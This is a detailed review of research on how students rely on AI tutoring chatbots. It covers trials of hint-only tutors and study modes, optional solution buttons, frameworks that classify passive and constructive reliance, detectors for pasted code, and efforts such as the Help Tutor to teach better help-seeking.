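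Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After watching a chatbot finish problems in seconds, people may find the same work slow and tedious. They have also had less chance to find out what they can do by themselves. The experiments didn't test either explanation. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had more practice, since they had just solved a dozen similar problems while many people in the AI group had copied the answers.

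Adults paid a few dollars for a session of fraction problems also have little reason to learn from it. The instructions in the second experiment invited them to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions". Students who need to pass an exam might use the same chatbot more carefully, but the Turkish students mostly didn't, even though their grades were at stake.

### People who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most had used it mainly to get answers.

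| Use of the chatbot | People | Correct on final problems | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did clearly worse. This resembles the Turkish result, where students with the hints chatbot matched the textbook group. But the two results don't necessarily confirm each other, because the Turkish students were randomly assigned a chatbot, while these people chose how to use theirs. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions, or more patient, to begin with. Chen's comparison of undergraduates has the same weakness.

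The 37 people who ignored the chatbot practised without AI, much as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. This is probably because people who were good at fractions, or wanted to do the work themselves, were more likely to ignore the chatbot. If so, the same kind of selection could explain some or all of the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

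Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing how many pretest problems each group solved and skipped, and found no significant differences. That helps, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it could miss real differences in skill or patience. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause, and say it is still unknown whether a chatbot that teaches by asking questions would avoid the harm. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same accurate chatbot, one limited to hints and the other free to give answers.

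They also doubt that such restrictions would solve the wider problem, calling them "band-aids" because AI makes it so tempting to hand work over. The Turkish trial is some evidence that restrictions can do more than that, but it took place under unusual supervision, with a teacher and a staff member watching each class to make sure that nobody opened another website. At home, a student who can't get an answer from GPT Tutor can ask ChatGPT.

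## Tutoring restrictions that students can switch off

GPT Tutor, which gives hints instead of answers, worked in a supervised classroom, but students do most of their homework unsupervised, where they can easily switch to a chatbot that gives answers. If the hints annoy a student enough that she switches, her teacher can't see what she asked or what help she got. Some designers have therefore kept the restrictions but let students turn them off.

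### A button that shows the solution

To find out what students do with that choice, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, built a programming assistant with optional guardrails. They used it in one weekly lab of an introductory course at a large Australasian university, in the week to 7 October 2024. Of the 1,034 students enrolled, 885 completed at least one of three tasks:

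- write a function that tests whether a number is prime;
- fix a function that should detect repeated values in a list, but compares each value with itself and so always finds a repeat;
- fix a function that adds up the values around one cell of a grid, but fails at the edges.

The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to explain concepts and never show code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button to have the model explain the problem and write the code. They lost no marks for pressing it. Staff had told the class they were welcome to use any feature, and the tasks counted for only 0.1% of the course grade.

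Half of the students pressed the button at least once. The exam scores in this table are averages from three supervised pen-and-paper exams.

| Tasks on which students used the button | Share of students | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73 |
| One | 18% | 72 |
| Two | 18% | 73 |
| All three | 14% | 66 |

Only the students who pressed the button on all three tasks did worse in the exams. One lab could hardly have lowered their scores by seven points across a whole course, so the gap must mostly reflect which students chose to press it. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press it on all three tasks.

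How many students looked something up also depended on the task. About 39% of students looked up the prime function and 38% looked up the grid, but only 17% looked up the repeated values, probably because that bug was easier to find.

Students in the bottom quarter left more of their work to the last day, but starting late made little difference to whether students used the button. About half used it whether they began six days before the deadline or on the day itself. Only those who began on the first day used it less (35%), and the overall differences between days could easily have been chance.

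Afterwards, 839 students explained their choice. The most common reason for using the button was to get unstuck or check their work, and some worked backwards from the solution to see how it was done. Others said they were short of time, curious about what the model would write, or lazy. One asked the staff not to "give us the option to be lazy". Students who avoided the button mostly wanted to solve the problems themselves or found the hints sufficient. A few felt using it was cheating, although staff had allowed it.

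The 50% figure might be lower with a better tutor. The lab instructions told students to ask the assistant to write the prime function, but its guardrails prevented this, so many students got a refusal with a button right beside it that would remove the restriction. The assistant also received the problem text only if the student supplied it, whereas the prompt behind the button included it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have frustrated students into asking for solutions. On the other hand, they couldn't count students who got code from ChatGPT or a friend.

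### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The main general-purpose chatbots now have similar optional restrictions. ChatGPT has study mode, Claude has learning mode and Gemini has Guided Learning. Each mode is supposed to guide a student through a problem with questions and hints.

ChatGPT's study mode began as a set of system instructions, which are text that a company adds to a conversation without showing it to the user. GPT Tutor worked in much the same way. OpenAI explained in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that instructions let it make changes quickly but led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later, but in March 2026 it still described study mode as running on instructions.

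By late 2026, study mode was available on every ChatGPT plan. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, students can turn it off by deleting the "Study" label from the message box, and they may sometimes get a direct answer even when it is on. Some institutions that use ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, can require study mode, which removes the option to turn it off. The requirement applies only to regular chats, not to Projects, which group related chats, or GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT.

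Schools seem to have less control over the accounts that teenagers use at home. OpenAI's *K-12 Workspace Settings* (2026) advises administrators on accounts for teachers and other staff. In August 2026, the company launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as support for learning outside the classroom. If a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can redirect her to study mode. The announcement does not report how often the software recognises a shortcut or how often students accept the redirection.

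Parents can also set "study hours", when new chats open in study mode but chats started earlier carry on as before. A teenager can't change settings that a parent manages while their accounts are linked. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that she can unlink the accounts, but her parent then gets a notification. She can also use another company's chatbot.

Google relies more on training. Its Guided Learning mode grew out of its work on LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, and is tuned to put understanding ahead of direct answers, according to *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training models with real tutoring data, reports that Claude's learning mode relied on instructions in 2025. It is unclear whether schools can lock students into either mode.

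*TeachLM* also describes a test of all three modes, done by hand in dozens of conversations. In that test, the chatbots often missed what a student needed, relied on multiple-choice questions, wrote too much and gave answers away. The test was informal, the people who ran it were developing a different approach, and the companies have since replaced the models involved. A larger test wasn't possible because outside software couldn't use any of the modes. Students can also sometimes talk a tutor into giving an answer that its instructions forbid.

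### Trials of study modes

No published trial seems to have compared a study mode with the same chatbot in its ordinary mode. The existing trials compare study modes with having no chatbot, so they can't show whether the restrictions themselves help.

OpenAI ran one of these trials with more than 300 college students and reported early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Some students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics with one of two versions of study mode. The others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Each session lasted about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience there was no clear difference, though technical problems had reduced some students' time with study mode.

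The company didn't report the spread of scores, so nobody can convert the 15% into standard deviations and compare it with other trials. It is now developing its own system for measuring how students learn with AI, and a larger study in Estonia involves nearly 20,000 students. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that responds to mixed results with a new measure. Tracking students for longer than one exam seems reasonable, but the measures should still include unassisted tests.

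Study mode's restrictions might not have caused the gain in microeconomics. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some of the students had access to ordinary ChatGPT. On a short test without AI, they scored 0.25 SD higher than those who hadn't had access, and they were still 0.27 SD ahead a week later.

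In the Turkish trial, by contrast, an unrestricted chatbot lowered exam scores. The tasks may explain the difference. The Turkish students were practising methods for solving problems, so copying an answer meant skipping the practice. At Middlebury, 44% of students with access used AI to explain difficult concepts and only 16% to draft text. Restricting answers prevents little copying when students mostly want explanations.

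In the other trial, in Sierra Leone, Google and the organisation Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons or to carry on as usual. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that after eight weeks, the classes with Guided Learning scored 0.26 SD higher (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49) on tests written and run by an outside firm, so the benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, but the July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists only 1,423 in the analysis.

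Students who began the trial with stronger skills gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a student who began one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for one who began one SD below. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading or computer skills held some students back.

Ghahramani reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of students' questions in the first week to 10% in the last, and takes this as proof that students wanted to understand, not just get answers. However, the students worked in pairs on shared devices, in lessons their teachers had planned around starter questions, and a teacher led a class discussion afterwards. The trial is fairly good evidence for this whole way of teaching, but much weaker evidence about a student alone at home who can turn Guided Learning off.

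### LearnLM with a human supervisor

Google and Eedi's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an earlier British trial of LearnLM itself, in which a person checked every message. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15 and from five schools, used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in their normal lessons.

Students who got the first question in a unit wrong received either short written hints or a chat with a tutor, depending on which group they had been randomly assigned to. Each tutoring session was also randomly assigned, before it began, to have its messages written by a human tutor or drafted by LearnLM. LearnLM was instructed to ask guiding questions and not reveal the answer, and it received the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft.

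| Result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new unit. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have been no better. Its lead over written hints is much more certain.

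The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed, and a later check of all 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own". The trial's accuracy results support that conclusion, but no student used LearnLM without a tutor reviewing its drafts.

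The edits show what an unsupervised student might have experienced. The most common reason for an edit, in 44% of cases, was to change the pace so the student didn't become exasperated. Tutors made such edits to about one in nine of all drafts. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had solved the problem and wanted to move on. One tutor recalled that students became so frustrated they "lost complete interest in the question", and said she then overrode the model.

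A student using a study mode has no human tutor to step in as Eedi's tutors did. She can switch the mode off or open another chatbot, and she is most likely to do so at the moments when those tutors intervened. The trial shows that LearnLM can draft good tutoring messages, but not that students would put up with all of them. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, which may have improved their pacing, but this trial can't show whether it did.

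### Good tutoring that students ignore

Developers often judge a tutoring model on a *benchmark*, a standard set of conversations or tasks for scoring models. Many tutoring benchmarks reward scaffolding, meaning guiding questions and small hints that don't reveal the answer. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what students do in response to scaffolding.

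They analysed more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. Four were benchmarks, in which an AI often played the student. The other five came from real students using chatbots, three of which had instructions to scaffold and two of which did not. A language model scored every turn for how much the tutor scaffolded and for the student's *uptake*. Uptake is high when a student answers the tutor's question or tries the step it suggests, and low when she ignores it and asks for something else. The table shows the range of average scores across the collections of each type.

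| Type of chat | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Student uptake (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Real use, with instructions to scaffold | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Real use, without such instructions | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The figure of 0.68 comes from Khan Academy, which makes the tutor Khanmigo, and that collection contains chats selected as examples of effective use. In the other two collections from scaffolding chatbots, uptake averaged 0.30 and 0.36, about half the level in the benchmarks. A model could therefore score well on a benchmark while many students ignore its questions.

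Some of this gap may have other causes. The benchmarks cover schoolchildren, while most of the real chats came from university students. In the benchmarks, the tutor also opens the conversation with a set question, which makes it easier to keep a student on one problem.

In one of the benchmarks, real pupils chatted with human tutors and their uptake averaged 0.76, so real students evidently can follow a tutor's lead. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students often don't follow a chatbot's lead because ignoring it has no social consequences, whereas ignoring a person seems rude. If so, that is another reason the Eedi trial may overstate LearnLM's performance. Its students knew that a tutor might use AI, but the screen looked the same whoever drafted the messages, so they had reason to be polite.

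Among the chats with scaffolding chatbots, those with more scaffolding also had somewhat more uptake (a correlation of 0.35). This doesn't show that more hints would make students more cooperative, because students' behavior can also affect how much a chatbot scaffolds. In one chat, the chatbot asked guiding questions until the student demanded the answer and got it, and her demand lowered both the scaffolding and uptake scores.

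A student can have low uptake without over-relying on the tutor. One who ignores a hint about the next step to ask why the method works would have low uptake, although she may be learning more than one who follows along. Neagu and colleagues make this point and add that someone who has been stuck for hours may just need the answer. They didn't measure learning, so their results can't show which students were right to ignore the tutor.

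### A logged solution or a strict lock

Designers who expect some students to bypass a tutor can either offer the solution openly and record who takes it, or withhold it and accept that some students will leave. Suppose, for example, that 100 students get stuck on a homework problem.

| What students do | Strict lock | Solution button |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working with hints | 60 | 45 |
| Press the button | – | 45 |
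| Go to another chatbot | 40 | 10 |

A button that switches off the tutoring restrictions might keep 30 students on the platform who would otherwise have left, but also tempt 15 who would have kept working. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't measure the real numbers because every student in their course had the button. An experiment could estimate them by giving the button to half of a class and comparing the two halves' exam scores and use of outside chatbots.

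The case for the button depends on what happens to the 30. If they copy the solution and nobody looks at the log, they are hardly better off than with ChatGPT. But a platform can put an explanation beside the solution and then set a similar problem, which an ordinary chatbot won't do unless the student asks. A teacher can also use the log to find students who need help. In the Australasian course, using the button once or twice was almost unrelated to exam results, but students who used it every time had clearly lower scores, so a teacher would learn more from repeated use than from a single click.

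Logging could also drive students away from the tutor. A student who knows that her teacher counts her requests may use ChatGPT instead to keep the count down. Teachers could reduce this risk by telling students what the log is for and not marking them down for using the button.

A strict lock makes more sense where students can't easily leave, as in the supervised lessons of the Turkish trial. It also suits students who know they will give in to temptation, like the one who asked not to have the option. At home, a lock protects students much less, and it hurts honest students who are stuck and have nobody to ask.

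For homework, it is probably better by default to make the solution take some effort to reach and to log when a student opens it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing the solution only after a student has been stuck for a long time, and England's standards call for friction or a teacher's approval before a student leaves tutoring mode. On an ordinary ChatGPT account, a student can leave study mode with one keystroke, and her teacher gets no record of it.

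## What students in a web programming course did with a chatbot's help

A teacher can't tell from a log of who opened a solution whether a student pasted it into her work or used it to find a mistake in her own attempt. RelianceScope, a framework by Jin and colleagues, is meant to capture that difference. Researchers use the chat log to classify how a student asked for help, and the record of her edits to classify what she did with the reply. The team tried it in a university web programming course and drew four design guidelines from the results.

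### Nine patterns of reliance

Jin and colleagues rate how students ask the chatbot for help, and how they use that help, as passive, active or constructive. They adapted the ratings from a scale of student engagement by Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie.

When she asks for help, she is:

- *passive* if she only signals that she needs it, for example by pasting in the instructions or asking for the answer;
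- *active* if she says what she needs help with, such as a particular error message or what a command does;
- *constructive* if she also chooses the form of the help, such as a hint, an example or a check of her own idea.

When she uses the reply, she is:

- *passive* if she takes it as it comes, whether she pastes it, retypes it or just reads it and moves on;
- *active* if she works on it, for example by correcting her own code, renaming variables or asking what a line means;
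- *constructive* if she makes something of her own from it, such as an experiment or her own version of the code.

The table illustrates each of the nine patterns with an invented example of a student programming the "Add" button of a to-do list.

| | Passive use | Active use | Constructive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive asking** | Pastes in the instructions, then pastes the reply into her code | Pastes in the instructions, then changes the variable names in the code she gets | Pastes in the instructions, reads the code and writes her own version |
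| **Active asking** | Asks why she gets an error, then copies the corrected line | Asks why she gets an error, then fixes the line herself | Asks how to add an item to a list, then works out the rest of the button |
| **Constructive asking** | Asks for an example, then copies it | Asks for a hint, then asks what one part of it means | Asks for a hint, then writes the code from it |

Real exchanges can be harder to classify. On their project page, Jin and colleagues show a student who typed "Give me an example of how to declare these objects", got a few lines of code and copied them exactly. They label the request constructive and the copying passive. But the student could use the example as it stood, so the request had much the same result as asking for the answer.

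Another student kept pasting in the task instructions but wrote the code independently, which is passive asking with constructive use. A third asked separately how to add to a list, create an object and define a method, then combined the pieces. By the same definitions, that is active asking with constructive use.

The researchers classify *segments*, each containing the messages and edits about one piece of knowledge. If a segment shows signs of more than one mode, they record the more engaged one. This rule picks up brief moments of effort, but it also makes students look somewhat less reliant than they were.

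Researchers using RelianceScope also note whether the knowledge a student was working on was focal or supporting, and use a pretest to check whether she already had it. Copying can be harmless in one segment and harmful in another, and Jin and colleagues don't rank the nine patterns from good to bad.

### What the students did

The students were undergraduates in computer science, electrical engineering and related fields. A week after a class on Vue.js, a toolkit for building interactive web pages, they had 20 minutes to build a to-do list app as part of a graded assignment. The website divided the job into six steps and provided some starter code. It also had a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, that had access to the correct code, though its instructions discouraged it from giving that code out straight away.

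Jin and colleagues analysed 79 students, ten of whom never used the chatbot. They excluded 11 others who had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably from a general chatbot. Those 11 may well have relied on AI more than the students they analysed, so the results probably understate over-reliance in the class.

The remaining chats contained 427 segments. In 44% of them, students both asked passively and used the reply passively. In about a quarter of these passive segments, the student just pasted the instructions into the chat and the reply into her code. In another 46% of all segments, students asked in one mode and used the reply in another, so a researcher who read only the requests would often have misjudged what students did with the replies. In the remaining 10% or so, students did both actively or both constructively.

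More engaged requests were weakly associated with more engaged use. Somers' D, which measures the association on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.092. Roughly, this means that when two segments with different modes of asking were compared, the more engaged request went with more engaged use about 9 percentage points more often than with less engaged use. The p-value of 0.024 probably overstates the evidence, because segments from the same student tend to resemble each other.

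Jin and colleagues suggest that a narrow question gets a short reply that students can fit into their own code, while a broad one gets a block of code that is easier to paste than to understand. That seems plausible. More motivated students might also ask better questions and make better use of the replies, but neither how students asked nor how they used the replies was related to their own ratings of their motivation or self-regulation.

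Students relied on the chatbot in similar ways whether or not they already knew the material. This worries the researchers, who would have liked students to leave work they already understood to the chatbot and save their effort for what they didn't know. They suggest that students may not have known where their gaps were, or that the chatbot treated everyone alike. However, the test had only one multiple-choice question for each piece of knowledge. A student can recognise the right line of code in a list without being able to write it, so students may have only partly known some of the material counted as known.

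Students also rarely changed their pattern. A segment with passive asking and passive use was immediately followed by another such segment 102 times, more often than chance would predict. Shifts from this pattern to more engaged ones were less common than expected. The session lasted 20 minutes, so this is evidence of habits within a single task, not over a term.

### Patterns and test scores

The average score on the ten-question test rose from 6 to 9. Some of that rise may have come from how the researchers gave the test. Students answered the same questions both times. The first time, the researchers told them the score wouldn't count and encouraged them to admit what they didn't know. The second time, the researchers told them the score would affect their grades. The study also had no comparison group without the chatbot.

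The researchers used a regression to estimate how students' final scores varied with the number of segments they had in each pattern, adjusting for the first test and the total number of segments. Each figure below is roughly the number of points associated with one more segment of that kind, with its 95% interval.

| | Passive use | Active use | Constructive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive asking** | −0.017 (−0.21 to 0.17) | +0.202 (−0.18 to 0.59) | +0.371 (0.04 to 0.70) |
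| **Active asking** | −0.615 (−0.98 to −0.25) | −0.176 (−0.57 to 0.22) | −0.049 (−0.64 to 0.54) |
| **Constructive asking** | +0.397 (−0.29 to 1.08) | −0.243 (−1.23 to 0.74) | +0.153 (−0.51 to 0.81) |

Only two of the nine intervals exclude zero. Students who asked passively but used replies constructively scored higher, and students who asked specific questions but copied the replies scored lower. Jin and colleagues take this as a hint that what students do with a reply matters more than how they ask for it. If they are right, designers should focus more on techniques that make students process a reply before using it.

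But the regression can't show that either pattern changed anyone's score. Students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wrote their own code may have been better programmers than a ten-question test could reveal. Those who asked about specific errors and copied the fixes may already have been struggling. The positive result is also weak evidence, because with nine patterns to test, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would appear statistically significant by luck even if none mattered.

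The other seven figures are mostly uninformative because some patterns were rare and scores averaged 9 out of 10, leaving little room for differences. For example, for students who were constructive in both asking for help and using it, the interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points per segment to a gain of 0.8.

The exception is passive asking with passive use, which was common enough to give a fairly narrow interval around zero. This pattern looks the most like over-reliance, yet it had no clear link with scores. Students may have mostly copied code they already understood, or a multiple-choice test may have missed a loss in their ability to write such code. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

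### Four guidelines

Most students said they were trying to limit how much they relied on AI, and only 2 of 91 reported having no strategy. Jin and colleagues conclude that students needed help to act on their intentions, and propose four changes, none of which the study tested.

The researchers advise teachers to divide an assignment into steps and reveal them one at a time. None of the 79 students asked the chatbot for the whole app at once, and the researchers think the six steps were a likely reason. They add that a student who switches to ChatGPT still has to work within the assignment's structure, which is an advantage over guardrails. However, every student had the steps, so nobody knows how many would have asked for the whole app without them, and the 11 excluded students may have asked for it elsewhere. Short instructions are also easy to paste into a chat, as the round trips show.

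The other three guidelines are for designers of chatbots. One is that the chatbot should split a broad request into subtasks and let the student pick the ones she needs help with. Seventeen students had said they struggled to work out what to ask or how to ask it, and some of them asked broad questions and got more of the solution than they wanted. If a student typed "make the Add button work", the chatbot might list four subtasks: read the text box, create an item, add it to the list and clear the box. She might realise that she can do three of them. The drawback is that programming courses teach students to break a problem into parts, and here the chatbot would do it for her.

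The researchers also suggest giving students feedback on how they use the chatbot, which might help those who stay in one pattern without noticing. The Help Tutor gave students this kind of feedback on their use of hints, and HelpCoach is a newer attempt to improve students' requests to a chatbot.

Finally, students could set the kind of help they want, either at the start or as they go. Twelve students had struggled to make the chatbot fit their own goals, such as getting a brief answer. A setting would save them from finding the right wording each time. But students may not choose the help they say they want. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), a study of 98 adolescents, about 70% said they wanted the AI to check their understanding. On average, 16% of a student's requests were for such a check, and at least half of the students never asked for one. The request figures are provisional,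 because an AI model sorted the requests and people are still checking its work. They suggest a setting would work better if it also changed what the chatbot did unprompted, for instance by having it ask a quick question after each explanation.

### Can software detect passive use?

A chatbot could give feedback at the right moment only if it could recognise passive use. Jin and colleagues therefore asked six language models to classify 150 segments that people had already labelled. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged segments that really are passive, and *recall* is the share of passive segments that the software flags:

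F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose 50 of 100 segments are passive, and the software flags 50 segments, 40 of them correctly. It has missed ten passive segments and wrongly flagged ten others, so precision and recall are both 80% and F1 is 0.80.

The best scores were 0.807 for passive asking and 0.760 for passive use. These are less impressive than they sound, because at least 44% of all segments were passive on each measure. If the 150 were typical, a program that called every segment passive would score at least 0.61. But even the researchers agreed with one another on only 84% of labels for asking and 72% for use.

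The models also judged exchanges that had already finished, because each segment included the student's next message and all her related edits. In a live lesson, a tutor could detect that a student had pasted the code only after she had done it. It could then perhaps ask her to explain a line, but it couldn't have prevented the copying.

Software can also look for copying without reading any text. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) used the timing and size of edits in writing and programming. The software identified wholesale pasting almost perfectly, with an F1 score of at least 0.997, and mistook no more than 0.5% of real work for it. But the pasting was simulated as large blocks of text arriving at once, the same pattern the software looked for. The software struggled to distinguish ordinary AI use from little or no use and, like simpler paste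 detectors, would miss slow retyping.

Davalos and Zhang argue that teachers should respond to a flag by talking with the student and never treat it as proof of misconduct, since the pasted text may be the student's own. A simpler rule they tested, which flags any burst of more than 511 characters, wrongly flagged 1.7% of real writing sessions. Even that low rate would produce about 50 false alarms in a school where 300 students each write ten essays.

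### Predicting a request before it arrives

Some researchers have tried to act earlier, by predicting what kind of request a student is about to make. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 480 students in two introductory Python courses as they typed, ran code and talked to an AI tutor that gave hints but never working code. The paper divides requests into *guided* ones, which state a specific need, and *dependent* ones, which leave the tutor to find the problem or choose the next step. "I don't know how to write a loop" would be guided, and "I'm stuck" dependent.

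Their software predicted the type of a request from the 15 seconds of activity before it, without seeing the request itself, with an AUROC of 0.717. Given a random dependent request and a random guided one, it would rank them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tutor that stepped in whenever the software predicted a dependent request would still often interrupt students who were about to ask a good question.

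Whether a student had edited or run any code before first asking for help was a much simpler and better sign of a dependent request. Of the 30 students who hadn't, 29 made a dependent first request (96.7%), compared with about 30% of those who had. This fits with requiring an attempt before giving help, though it doesn't prove that an attempt improves the question. Students who start on their own may be better at asking anyway, and a student who has written nothing has less to be specific about.

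Of the students who asked for help immediately, about 97% finished the task, compared with 67% of those who had worked longest and hit the most errors before asking. Finishing with a tutor's help isn't the same as learning, but a system that treated early requests as the main warning sign would overlook the students who were struggling most.

Barron and colleagues also tested a tutor that adapted to what each student had just done. If a student had done nothing since the last reply, extra instructions had the tutor take a different angle and usually end with one concrete thing to try. If the student kept running code and hitting errors, the tutor gave more direct help immediately. A morning class used the ordinary tutor and an afternoon class used the adaptive one. Students neither edited nor ran code in 50.0% of the gaps between requests in the morning class, compared with 20.7% in the afternoon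 class.

That is a large difference, but students weren't randomly assigned to the classes, and they weren't tested without help. The measure is also imperfect because the ordinary tutor asked a question in each reply, so a student who thought hard and answered it in the chat would count as having done no work. More of the afternoon students completed the task (43.5% against 33.3%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

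Another option is to leave the response to a teacher. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system that shows an instructor how students are using their AI assistants during a lesson and lets the instructor adjust the assistants' behaviour. Its developers used it in a class of 54. A teacher might know why a student is pasting code, so a mistaken flag would do less harm, but the teacher would have to watch a screen while running the lesson.

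### Which replies lead to progress

Detection is useful only if the tutor then gives a better reply. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) examines 16,851 ChatGPT replies to 203 students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A language model labelled the style of each reply and judged from the student's next message whether they were making progress or still had the same problem.

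| Style of reply | Next message showed progress | Problem remained |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the student's work | 82.4% | 1.4% |
| Explained before answering | 79.5% | 2.7% |
| Wrote code | 78.1% | 5.4% |
| Gave steps to follow | 78.0% | 3.2% |
| Gave a hint | 76.9% | 5.8% |
| Diagnosed a bug | 74.8% | 11.6% |
| Gave a direct answer | 62.7% | 8.9% |

The progress results seem to give mixed support for withholding answers, since direct answers came last but replies that simply wrote the code did slightly better than hints. The measure counts a student as making progress if she moves on with the task, which she can do by pasting in working code without learning anything. It also ignores replies that had no next message, so a direct answer that solved the problem and ended the chat wouldn't count as progress.

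Students who asked ChatGPT to check their work already had some work to check, which may explain why that style came first. The link between style and progress was small overall, but stronger when students were confused or the task was demanding. When highly confused students were fixing a bug, the problem remained after 15.0% of direct answers and 8.3% of other replies. A tutor might therefore help more by explaining the cause of a bug than by giving the fix, though only an experiment could confirm that.

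A student's next message may also be a poor predictor of her exam results. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) rated how much help 14,637 replies gave, in what appear to be chats from the same course. The amount of help was related to what students did next, but it added little to predictions of their scores on three later exams beyond their earlier results and their behavior in the chats. More than 95% of the replies either explained or solved the problem, so the chatbot rarely withheld help from these students.

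## Helping students ask better questions

A guardrail protects students only while they use the chatbot that has it. Students who learn to ask for a hint or a check of their work instead of an answer could do so with any chatbot, including one they use at home. Teaching this habit would reduce over-reliance only if students kept it after the training ended, and it would be worthwhile only if students who ask better questions also learn more.

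### The Help Tutor's rules for asking

Long before ChatGPT, Vincent Aleven, Ido Roll and colleagues tried to teach this habit with the Help Tutor, an addition to the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. The geometry program marked each step of a problem as right or wrong, and offered hints about the current step and a glossary of theorems. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe the Help Tutor and its tests in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*.

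The designers wrote a set of rules for what a good help-seeker would do at each moment. An early version had 57 rules. In outline, a student should:

1. Look at the next step, and try it if it's familiar and she has a clear sense of what to do.
2. Otherwise get help: the glossary if she roughly knows what she needs, or a hint if the step is new to her.
3. Read the hint, and ask for another only if she still can't go on.
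4. Try the step.
5. If it's wrong, fix it if she can see how, and ask for a hint if she can't.

Suppose the step is to find the angle outside a triangle, next to a corner of 70°. A student who remembers that angles on a straight line add up to 180° should just try 110°. One who remembers only that there is a theorem about straight lines should look it up in the glossary. One who has no idea should ask for a hint.

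The Help Tutor compared each of a student's actions with the rules and displayed a message when she broke one. If she kept failing without asking for help, the message might be "Perhaps you should ask for a hint". If she rushed, it might advise her to slow down. A correct answer could still trigger a message if she seemed to have guessed it. The Help Tutor never praised good help-seeking, and Koedinger and colleagues came to think this was a mistake.

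Some evidence suggested that these rules were sensible. Students who broke them more often tended to learn less geometry, though not in every dataset. Students also made much the same kinds of help-seeking error in a unit on angles as other students did in a unit on scatterplots (a correlation of 0.89), so the rules weren't specific to geometry.

### Better habits but no better geometry

The researchers ran two classroom experiments, with 58 and 67 students. In both, one group used the geometry program alone and the other used it with the Help Tutor. In the second, the Help Tutor group also had lessons on help-seeking, with short videos, and did exercises in which they predicted whether they could apply a new theorem and then checked their predictions.

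Education Week (2011) reported how often students who clicked for help went straight through the hints to the final answer.

| Experiment | Ordinary program | With the Help Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 48% |
| Second, over four months | 60% | 45% |

The feedback reduced help abuse, although nearly half of the clicks for help were still attempts to get the answer. Students with the Help Tutor also spent longer on each hint before asking for the next one.

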